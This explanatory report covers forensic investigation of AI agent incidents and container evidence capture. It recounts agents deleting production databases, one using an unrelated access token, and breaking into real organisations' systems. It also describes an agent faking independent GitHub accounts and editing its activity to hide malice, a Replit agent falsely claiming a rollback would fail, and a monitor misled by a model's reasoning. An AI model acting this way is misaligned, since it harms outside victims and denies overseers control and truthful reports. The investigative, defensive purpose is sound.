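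Evidence can also survive because a site is neglected. Reuters' list of sites with traces of the wiki agents includes a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a 20-year-old hobby site about text-editing software. None of the owners of these obscure sites answered Reuters' messages. The posts survived, but an investigator would also want the sites' access logs, which might show when each post arrived and from which network address. An owner who doesn't answer messages is unlikely to have kept those logs or to provide them.

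Some service owners notice unusual activity and see no reason to investigate. Microlink, which runs web browsers that customers control remotely, saw about 200,000 unusual requests in June. They were a tiny part of its monthly traffic, and it allowed them to continue. In September it found its name in 11 of the roughly 14,600 recovered wiki edits, dated between 26 May and 17 June. The dates overlap, but the overlap doesn't show how many of the 200,000 requests came from the agents. By September, any log with a 60-day retention period would have lost the June entries.

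Other copies disappeared quickly. The archive Kane used was offline by 9 August. One program Kane recovered from it was designed to fetch its commands from three web addresses, but all three had stopped working, so the commands were missing. Investigators can search public services after an incident, but they cannot rely on finding anything there.

Publicity can also make a source disappear sooner, because the host has good reason to remove stolen keys and attack code once it knows about them. Removing them protects the victims but destroys evidence unless someone copies it first, as OpenAI did with the outside storage account.

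### Publishing the data

The payloads contained working details of a real attack, including Hugging Face's access keys and descriptions of its internal systems. Hugging Face had revoked all of the keys in July, but the descriptions could still help an attacker until the company changed those systems. The researchers therefore removed the descriptions from the published dataset, along with all credentials and personal information. At Hugging Face's request, they also removed the names of users and repositories. They withheld the names of the link shorteners, and any data they had not decoded, since they could not know what the undecoded data contained.

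*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes a similar problem that came up earlier. The investigators found a file of stolen data in a public repository, and it included cloud storage credentials. They stopped investigating at that point and worked with Hugging Face to get exposed keys taken down. Testing whether the credentials still worked would have shown how serious the exposure was, but it would have meant using stolen keys on someone else's systems.

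Anyone can download the dataset and examine how the recovered scripts worked. But the shorteners' names are redacted, so other researchers cannot easily collect the links again to check whether the team missed some or joined fragments wrongly. Hugging Face's confirmation partly makes up for this. The company described the payloads as duplicates of ones it already had, so what it mainly learned was that copies were still public.

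The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September, four days and one day before publication. According to 听雨, OpenAI replied that it had not yet had time to study the report in detail, but that the activity was consistent with its own continuing investigation. In a separate statement the same day, OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' behaviour in training and testing more widely, which would take months. It said most of what it had examined so far was ordinary research, such as reading public web pages, and most of the violations had little or no effect on outside services. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute that assessment from the public dataset, because most of the requests in it have no reply.

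## Five smaller incidents and what their records showed

The Hugging Face investigation drew on records from the victim, the agents' outside base and the company running the agents. In five smaller incidents from 2025 and 2026, people started with much less: some firewall alerts, a missing database, an odd data transfer or, in Anthropic's case, no warning.

### Firewall alerts during training at Alibaba

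ROME is a language model that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks as an agent, using sandboxes for practice. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the first sign of trouble came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

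The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with system telemetry (the servers' measurements and event records) and with the stored traces of the agent's work. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the traces of those episodes contained the tool calls that had started the traffic. The agent's instructions didn't include any of this.

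The traces were detailed enough for such a comparison because the team needed them for training. Each contains the agent's tool calls, file edits and results, and sometimes its reasoning. The software also sent every model request from a sandbox through a proxy, and each request included the agent's history up to that point. An operator should store all these requests outside the sandbox, not just the last one, because it may contain only a summary of the earlier steps.

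Matching network records to traces by time takes four steps.

1. Put all the records on one clock. If the firewall's clock is 40 seconds ahead of the training servers' clocks, subtract 40 seconds from every alert.

2. Find out which machine had the alert's source address at that moment. Many sandboxes may share one server's address, in which case the firewall record identifies only the server.

3. List the tool calls that were running on that machine at the time, with some allowance for clock errors and for delays in raising the alert.

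4. Read those tool calls and check whether any of them could have produced that kind of traffic to that destination.

The third step can be very misleading on a busy server. Suppose a server runs 50 sandboxes, and each is executing code 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none is executing code at a given moment is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An investigator would find a matching tool call for about 99.5% of alerts, even if a faulty backup program had caused every one.

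A match is much more informative if the investigator can narrow the alerts down to one sandbox. If a sandbox executes code 10% of the time and there are 20 bursts of traffic from it, chance would produce about two matches, so 18 would be strong evidence of a connection. The investigator has to count bursts rather than alerts, because a single coincidence could make 500 alerts in the same ten seconds all match. A simple check is to shift all the alert times by, say, 37 minutes and count again. If the number of matches hardly falls, the original matches are weak evidence of a connection.

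Network traffic can closely match the timing of an agent's work without being caused by the agent. If a start-up script contacts an internal server whenever a sandbox opens, that traffic will always coincide with the agent's work. An agent can also cause traffic that matches no tool call, for example by starting a background program that sends nothing for an hour.

*Let It Flow* describes the coincidence as consistent but gives no match rate, so the conclusion depends mostly on the fourth step. The tool calls explained the traffic, which they would not have done if a backup program or an outside intruder had caused it. The irregular timing also makes a scheduled job less likely. It remains unclear how many episodes were involved and how much computing power the mining used. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks and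 may pick up unwanted methods on the way. That is plausible, but traces of what an agent ran cannot establish why training made it likely to act that way.

### Two deleted databases

In two other cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The owner noticed quickly both times and could question the agent in the same conversation.

The first agent belonged to Replit, a service that writes and hosts software for its customers. Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the service, reported on X in July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to make no more changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked, which no database log could confirm or disprove, and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said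 the company had backups. The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

More is known about the second case. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026 and names the company as PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor. When a credential did not match, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

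Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It quotes the same request as Crane's account, so the two agree on what the agent sent. The request alone would not have identified an agent. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's interface handled it exactly as it would have handled one from an automatic build system. A log at Railway could lead an investigator to the token and its owner, but the investigator would need the record of the Cursor session to attribute the request to the agent.

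The two accounts differ on whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that Railway's process had not made the choice obvious. Both can be right about what they saw. A record of how the token was created would show which options Crane had on screen.

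They differ more sharply on the backups. Crane believed that Railway kept them on the deleted volume and that the newest surviving copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported three months of reservations as lost. But Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab did not say which copy Railway used.

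In both cases, people had been told that data was gone when it was not. An investigator who sees an empty backup list should ask the provider to stop deleting data before concluding anything from the list. The same copies may hold evidence as well as business data, since investigators can compare a database restored to the minute before an incident with its state afterward.

While Railway was still looking, PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. This resembles reconstructing an agent's actions from other companies' logs, and it had similar gaps. Some newer customers appeared in the payment system but had no account in the restored database. Now that the original data is back, PocketOS could compare the rebuilt bookings with it, which would be a rare measurement of how accurate this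 kind of reconstruction is.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, which suggests that the agent remembered what it had done.

A language model doesn't keep a memory of an event in that sense. When somebody asks it a question, the surrounding software sends it the conversation so far, or a shortened version, with the question at the end. The model then generates a likely continuation. It can draw on anything in that conversation, including its own earlier reasoning, and its calculations on that text may resemble the ones it made at the time. But nothing in the process ensures that the answer describes the calculations that led to the deletion. When an angry user asks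 "why did you do it?", a likely continuation is an apology with reasons, because the model was trained on many such apologies.

The PocketOS answer is still useful if an investigator treats each sentence as a claim to check.

| Claim in the agent's answer | Where to check it | What the published evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted a volume | The request to Railway | Confirmed by both companies |
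| Nobody had asked it to | The user's instructions in the transcript | Crane agrees; the instructions are not in his post |
| It broke a rule against destructive commands | Cursor's and PocketOS's written rules | Crane found similar wording, but the rule it quoted concerns git, a tool for managing code |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | Tool calls before the deletion | Not in Crane's post |
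| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning written before the deletion | Not in Crane's post |

The last claim matters most for explaining why the agent acted, but it has the least support. Reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence because nobody had complained yet, though even that may not match what determined the action. Railway's explanation is no better supported on this point. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but Railway's servers received only a token and a command.

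An agent's answers can also help an investigator decide where to look. The agent might name a file that contained a token, or a rule that two documents state differently, which a person can then check. Asking takes little effort. The investigator should save the transcript first and question a copy, because asking in the original conversation adds text to it and may cause the software to summarise earlier steps. The copy should have no working tools, since the agent might otherwise try to repair the damage.

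### Unusual traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

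AISI had been testing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given them internet access. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automatic scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. In ten runs it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The activity had started on 25 July, about three days before the alert, which came from a general security alarm rather than one designed to watch the test.

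The transcripts were essential for working out who had done what. On GitHub, one account proposed the change and another vouched for it, so a reader of the public page would have seen two people agreeing. Willison (2026) describes a figure from AISI's technical report in which the agent's summarised reasoning shows that it controlled both accounts and planned to delay the second account's comment to make it look independent. After a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless, and an investigator with only the public page might have found the edited version.

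Even an account name did not reliably identify one agent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents used those accounts. To attribute a post to a run, AISI would need to find the tool call that wrote it, as the METR and Redwood researchers did with the message board at OpenAI.

AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The *Incident Report* does not mention whether anyone made copies first or whether staff saved the machines' memory before ending the runs. It does not estimate how many actions the automatic scans might have missed, although AISI was auditing older tests for similar behaviour.

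AISI's main unanswered question was when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Its analysis had given mixed results. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but this cannot fully explain its behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI planned an independent review by METR and was still negotiating its scope.

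### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic discovered its incidents by checking the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, not through an alarm. It began the checks on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day. In six runs, three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, gave them access.

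The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing. Neither had noticed anything, so without the stored transcripts, probably nobody would have connected the break-ins with Claude.

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find those runs, and the agent missed a set. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered this incident.

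Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

Finding all four again is a fairly weak test of the search. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about once in 16 attempts, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The initial scan would also miss a transcript if the agent ran a script that contacted an outside system but no address appeared in the text. A better test would be to plant several dozen varied, artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

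By the time Anthropic published its assessment in September, it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with METR. These terms are broader than those for the outside study at OpenAI.

Even when investigators have broad access, readers may not see the evidence. In a separate inquiry into how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. For the most serious of the four incidents, Anthropic published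 the transcript, so outsiders can check the assessment of that incident against the agent's actions.

### Testing what Claude said it believed

In that incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them.

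Several experiments led to the change. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the evidence, but the preceding text had led it to interpret that evidence differently.

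Researchers also resampled the transcript, which means they cut it off at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence and let the model continue many times. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, extra evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. With or without the extra evidence, it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations. If its stated belief in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more. An unambiguous message that a target was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, so clear evidence could change what it did. It seems to have been willing to proceed as long as some doubt remained.

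Resampling changed the interpretation of another incident, in which an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic had first cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in others, but the single original transcript had made a rare outcome look typical.

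The answers to researchers' questions were just as unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Asked at various points in the transcript whether it was authorised to do this, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. This was correct, but it is poor evidence that the model knew this during the attack. The PocketOS confession has the same weakness, because the agent wrote it after the deletion, in response to a pointed question.

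Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Its answers also changed when the software shortened its history. Before the second shortening, it almost never acknowledged real-world effects, and immediately afterwards it did so about 40% of the time. The past events were the same, but the model was working from different text. An investigator who questions an agent should therefore ask several times, in different wordings and from different points in the transcript, and report how much the answers vary.

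Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into written descriptions. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of them (19%) the description contained a sign that the environment was real. These descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Other models graded most of the answers in these experiments, and people could not check them all, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

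All of this work required running the models again, which the outside researchers at OpenAI could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Resampling also does not replay the real event. For the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the tools' replies, and the starting transcript already contained hours of the agent's own behaviour.

When Anthropic ran an AI monitor over the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the monitor believed the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor noticed the harm mainly because the model had mentioned it. To guard against both being misled by an agent's reasons and relying on them to notice harm, reviewers can judge the tool calls and results first, write down what they think happened,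 and only then read the reasons.

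## Capturing a container before it is deleted

OpenAI wiped compromised machines on 20 July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute stopped its test runs eight days later. Neither organisation's report mentions a copy of the machines' memory. Responders can preserve a live workload with a snapshot of its disk, an image of its host's memory, or a checkpoint of a single container. The last two must be taken while the container is still running.

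### Disks and host memory

A disk snapshot records the contents of a storage volume at one moment. Copying a one-terabyte physical drive over USB 3.0 takes at least 40 minutes, but SANS explains that a cloud snapshot takes seconds whatever the size of the disk. The provider delays copying the data and keeps the old version of any block that changes in the meantime. A snapshot of the host includes the files a container wrote if the container still exists, but it does not include memory. AWS also cannot snapshot instance stores, the temporary disks that come with some of its virtual machines.

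To make a memory image, responders load a tool such as LiME into the host's Linux kernel, and the tool writes the host's entire memory, including that of every container, to a file. The file identifies programs by process number, and AWS's *How to automate incident response for Amazon EKS on Amazon EC2* warns that investigators cannot match these numbers to pods later unless somebody recorded the matches while the pods were running. Programs also keep changing the memory during the copy, which takes just over two minutes for 64 gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second.

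### A checkpoint step by step

A checkpoint saves one container's memory and changed files. Kubernetes relies on CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source tool that can save a running program and restart it later. Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023) demonstrates the method on a small web service. In the tutorial, the service creates a file and holds a random key in memory before the checkpoint is taken.

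1. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each machine. The request names the container and its pod. The kubelet passes it to the container runtime, the software that actually runs containers, which uses CRIU to do the work. By default, the kubelet cancels the request if it takes longer than two minutes.

2. CRIU freezes every process in the container so that the memory cannot change during copying. In the demonstration, the processes stood still for about 0.12 seconds.

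3. CRIU injects a little code into each process, as *Seamless Transitions* (2025) describes, and uses it to write the memory to disk. In the demonstration it scanned 7,800 pages (blocks of 4 KiB) and saved 2,198 of them, or 8.6 MiB. It also saved details of the processes and other resources.

4. The runtime adds every file that differs from the container's original image and packs everything into one archive on the host. The archive's name includes the pod, the container and the time. The container then carries on running.

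5. An investigator copies the archive to another machine and unpacks it. This one contained three processes, the new file and a log of three web requests. An ordinary text search of the saved memory found the key.

The key was also in the log, because the author had sent it in a web address. Memory matters more when a program received data over an encrypted connection and never wrote it to disk. In the supplier case, a checkpoint at 02:14 might have preserved the temporary credential, the script the agent was running and the data it was about to send.

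Investigators can also restart the copy in an isolated environment and watch what it does. *KEP-2008*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, states that the original container will never detect the checkpoint. That is reasonable for a pause of 0.12 seconds, but *Run-time application migration using checkpoint/restore in userspace* (2023) found that checkpoint time grows in proportion to memory. At the demonstration's rate, saving 16 GiB would take roughly half a minute. An agent waiting for a command to finish could notice that delay or find that its connections had timed out.

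### What checkpoints can't yet do

Kubernetes 1.25 introduced container checkpointing as an experimental (alpha) feature in 2022. *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists it as beta, and on by default, since version 1.30. The container runtime must also support it, or checkpoint requests fail. Administrators usually have to send the request from the machine where the container runs.

Kubernetes (2026) added alpha support for checkpointing a whole pod in version 1.37, released on 26 August. This would help investigators when an agent's software and its tools run in separate containers of the same pod. If a responder checkpoints the containers one at a time, the second can change or delete evidence while CRIU copies the first. However, Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) limits the initial design to starting slow applications faster and recovering long jobs after a failure. It excludes shared volumes and attached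 devices such as graphics processors, and postpones rules for how long to keep checkpoints.

Graphics processors can also make single-container checkpoints fail, since CRIU needs a plug-in for each type of processor. Most agents call a model over the network, so their sandboxes don't need a graphics processor. A company that runs its own model in a container may be able to checkpoint the agent's container but not the model's.

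The archive contains every password, key and private message that was in the container's memory. KEP-5823 describes removing only the secrets as infeasible. Anyone who can read the archive can use any credential in it that still works, so responders should restrict access to the archive and revoke those credentials. Repeated checkpoints can also fill the host's disk. Kubernetes then treats the host as unhealthy and may remove other pods from it, along with their evidence.

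None of this helps with a serverless function, because the customer can't reach the kubelet or the host's kernel. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) points out that a function's memory may contain decrypted data and credentials for only a single run. The customer can keep only what the function sends elsewhere before it finishes, plus whatever the provider logs. Some managed Kubernetes services restrict access to the host without blocking it entirely. The security company Synacktiv found that on one version of AWS's service, responders can't log in to the host and have to start a privileged pod on it instead.

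### How soon a container is gone

Suppose something suspicious happens in a container whose remaining lifetime follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes. The chance that the container still exists after a delay of *d* minutes is

P(*d*) = exp(−*d* ÷ 5)

This assumes that a container's chance of ending in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been running. Real clusters mix jobs that last seconds with servers that run for weeks, so the last column of the table shows an invented mixture with the same overall mean, in which 90% of containers have a mean of 30 seconds left and 10% have a mean of 45.5 minutes.

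| Delay before capture | Still there, exponential | Still there, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 95% | 65% |
| 1 minute | 82% | 22% |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 9% |
| 15 minutes | 5% | 7% |

CloudTrail delivers its logs after an average delay of about five minutes. By the time an alarm based on them arrived, 63% of the containers in the exponential example would be gone, and 91% of those in the mixture. If an analyst then needed ten minutes to read the alarm and log in, about one container in 20 would be left in the exponential example. The share left in the mixture would be slightly larger, but only because its long-running servers would still be there. Practically all its brief jobs would have ended.

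To catch 95% of containers in the exponential example, capture has to start within about 15 seconds, so software has to start it, and the software needs an alarm to trigger it. In the supplier case, nobody noticed a problem until 09:00, so a checkpointing system would have helped only if it had been running all night. For incidents like that, investigators depend on records that are continuously saved outside the container while it runs, such as transcripts or a trace of its requests to the kernel.

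### Capturing before killing

Defenders can also destroy evidence by killing a container before its memory has been captured. Srinivasan and Paramadilok planted data in a container's memory, then started a capture and a kill command at the same time. The kill was faster, and the data was lost in all 1,000 trials. When their software delayed the kill until the capture had finished, they recovered the data in all 1,000.

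Waiting for the capture delayed containment by 0.14 seconds and produced about 10 MB of data per event. Both are small enough to accept in most incidents, though Elastic's burst of 56 AWS calls reportedly took almost exactly as long as the delay. The containers in these trials were small, and one with more memory would take longer to copy.

Srinivasan and Paramadilok also tried copying a container at regular intervals after an alert. This recovered long-lived data in all 200 trials but always missed data that appeared only briefly between copies. Copying the container every two seconds froze it 4.9% of the time and added 59.2 KB of data a second, which would come to about 5 GB a day.

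The method delays only the kill commands that defenders send through it. It cannot stop the kernel from ending a process under the kernel's own security rules, or a program from deleting itself. It also does not help with containers that finish their job, as Sysdig found most very short-lived containers do. It would suit the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is developing for its evaluations, because the operator controls the kill command and could save the container first.

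### AWS's automated system

AWS publishes a ready-made capture system, the Automated Forensics Orchestrator. The original version handled virtual machines (AWS, 2022), and a later version also handles Kubernetes clusters that run on them.

In AWS's Kubernetes example, a threat detection service raises an alert about a pod, and an analyst selects the alert and clicks "Forensic Isolation". The orchestrator finds the pod's host machine and checks that nobody has marked it as exempt. It then copies the host's memory to storage while taking a snapshot of its disk. After copying the memory, it cuts the pod's network access, revokes the pod's role sessions and stops the cluster from placing new pods on the host. Finally, it starts a separate machine with forensic tools, loads the evidence, runs the analysis and notifies the security team.

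A short-lived container may be deleted before an analyst clicks to start the capture. A company can remove that delay by having its monitoring software start the capture directly, but then a false alarm can isolate a healthy machine. The orchestrator also doesn't record which process belonged to which pod unless the company adds that step. AWS suggests that some teams may prefer to leave it out, to touch a compromised cluster as little as possible.

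AWS has published times for a simpler system that collects only disks.

| Disks to collect | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with one 8 GB volume | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One machine with four 8 GB volumes | 11 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Four machines with one 8 GB volume each | 11 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |

AWS explains that the automated time stays the same because the system handles all the volumes in parallel. The 11 minutes end when the finished copies are in the evidence store. The snapshot records the disk's contents at the start, so a container that disappears after four minutes still leaves its files in the copy, although its memory would be lost.

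AWS is inconsistent about whether to isolate a pod before or after copying its memory. The orchestrator copies first, but the sample plan in AWS's *Incident response and forensics* cuts off the network and revokes credentials before capturing memory. Isolating first limits the damage, but it breaks the connections an investigator would want to see, and an agent that reads the resulting errors may try something else. Copying first leaves the agent free to act until the copy finishes. Checkpointing a small container takes a fraction of a second, so copying first is usually the better choice. Taking a full image of a large host can take minutes, which is hard to justify while an agent is still stealing credentials.

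### What a preserved agent host contains

If responders save the machine in time, they may find a detailed record of the agent's work. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested this in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers or cloud machines. Users send it requests through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can run commands, control a web browser and send emails.

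Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and saved an image of the disk. They then performed one action, such as setting up the assistant or giving it a request, and saved another image. Software compared the two images and listed every file created, deleted, renamed or changed between them. After filtering out the operating system's activity, they read the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done. They also studied OpenClaw's source code to find where it stores data.

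Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder.

| Evidence | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results and some reasoning | The model's provider decides how much reasoning to return |
| Settings and their backups | Model, permissions and message channels | Backups give only an approximate history |
| Memory and instruction files | What the agent had saved about its user and its work | A user's own edits do not appear in the transcript |
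| Scheduled jobs and their run logs | Tasks that start without a new message | A job's steps may be in a separate transcript |
| List of subagents | Helper agents, their tasks and their start and end times | By default, OpenClaw may remove entries after an hour |
| Runtime logs, kept outside the folder | Start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it. They can check whether the transcript is intact by comparing it with the runtime logs. A tool call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript. The logs last only a day, so investigators have to save the disk quickly to make this check.

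An investigator can trace an action to a request by working backwards through these files. Suppose the agent emails a customer list to a supplier at 03:00. The tool call and its result share an identifier, so the investigator can match them and confirm that the email went out. The transcript belongs to a scheduled job. An earlier transcript contains the tool call that created the job, just after the user wrote "keep our suppliers up to date". Any reasoning saved between the message and that tool call may show how the message led the agent to make the call.

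Gruber and Hilgert grade each action by how much of it came from the agent.

- Directly instructed: the user asked the assistant to send the customer list.
- Derived from an ambiguous instruction: the user asked it to keep suppliers up to date, as in the example.
- Initiated by the agent: nobody asked for anything of the kind.
- Indeterminate: the transcript in which the agent created the job is missing.

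When the main agent gives a task to a subagent, OpenClaw stores the instruction in the subagent's transcript as a message from the "user". An investigator grading an action from that transcript alone could blame a person for something the main agent decided. The investigator can correct this mistake by checking the record of how the subagent started.

Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of OpenClaw, a fast-changing program, on one operating system. They left out memory and network traffic and did not test how long the evidence lasts. They catalogued the kinds of evidence OpenClaw leaves but did not measure what share of an agent's actions appears in that evidence. Other agent software may keep much less. In an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents, investigators recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. AutoGen had largely stopped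 keeping runtime logs, but the investigators also hadn't looked for that kind of evidence.

Deleting a container that runs OpenClaw also deletes this folder, unless the folder is on a separate volume. OpenClaw can also run its commands in a separate sandbox. The host then has each command and its output, but files the commands created may be deleted with the sandbox.

### Why a rerun can turn out differently

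Giving the agent the same request again on a preserved host may not reproduce what it did the first time. Gruber and Hilgert fixed everything they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically from one run to the next. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of tasks that it checks regularly. An investigator looking only for scheduled jobs would miss the reminders in that file.

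One reason is that models choose their words partly at random. A different word early on can lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the model's next input, so two runs tend to diverge. Always picking the most probable word reduces the variation, but tiny rounding differences between servers can still change the choice when two options are nearly tied.

Giving the model the same input is also hard. OpenClaw assembles that input from the conversation, memory files, instructions and available tools, all of which change over time, and does not save the result. Outside services also change, so a web page that the agent read at 02:14 may be different by 09:00.

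Even a perfect checkpoint of the container usually doesn't include the model, which runs on its provider's machines. The restored software continues from where it stopped, but its next request to the model gets a new answer, possibly from an updated model. The restored agent may also still hold working credentials, so investigators should keep it off the network in case it repeats any damage it did.

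A rerun that goes differently is weak evidence that the original event didn't happen as reconstructed. If an agent deletes a database in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletion in 20 independent reruns is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Many reruns can show roughly how often an agent makes a particular choice under similar conditions.

If the transcript includes the model's original outputs, investigators can feed those to the restored software instead of calling the model. The software will then request the same tool calls, provided the rest of its state matches. Investigators can also rerun the agent's scripts in a sandbox with a kernel sensor and may see which files and programs each script touched, but they will learn nothing new about why the model chose to run those scripts.

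## Tracing cause and effect across containers, functions and agents

Investigators who have saved a container, a kernel log and a transcript still have to work out which event led to which. They can do this by building a provenance graph. Its nodes include programs, files, network connections and database records, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influenced the second. If one program writes a file and another reads it, an arrow runs from the first program to the file and another from the file to the second program.

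### Tracing back from the damage

Suppose the agent in the supplier case read a web page before the bank details changed. Records from the host, the function and the database give these events:

| Time | Event | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:04 | The agent's program downloads web page A | page A → program |
| 02:14:06 | The program reads its instructions | instructions → program |
| 02:14:08 | The program writes changes.csv | program → changes.csv |
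| 02:14:10 | The program writes activity.log | program → activity.log |
| 02:14:11 | The program reads changes.csv | changes.csv → program |
| 02:14:12 | The program calls the function | program → function |
| 02:14:13 | The function overwrites the bank details | function → bank details |
| 02:14:14 | The program downloads web page B | page B → program |

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, dates this kind of reconstruction to BackTracker, a 2003 research tool that starts from the damage and works back towards the cause.

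1. Put the damaged object into an empty graph, with the time of the damage as its deadline.

2. Read the log from the last event to the first.

3. If an event influenced an object in the graph before that object's deadline, add the arrow and the object it came from. The time of the event becomes the new object's deadline, because anything that reached it later came too late to contribute.

4. Continue to the beginning of the log.

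In the supplier case, the backward trace adds the function to the graph, then the program, then changes.csv, and finally the instructions and page A. It leaves out page B because that page arrived after the damage, and activity.log because nothing in the graph read it. The graph therefore contains six of the eight objects. An investigator can also trace forwards from page A to find everything else it might have affected.

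An arrow means only that influence was possible. Page A could have contributed to the damage, and so could the instructions.

### When everything seems to depend on everything

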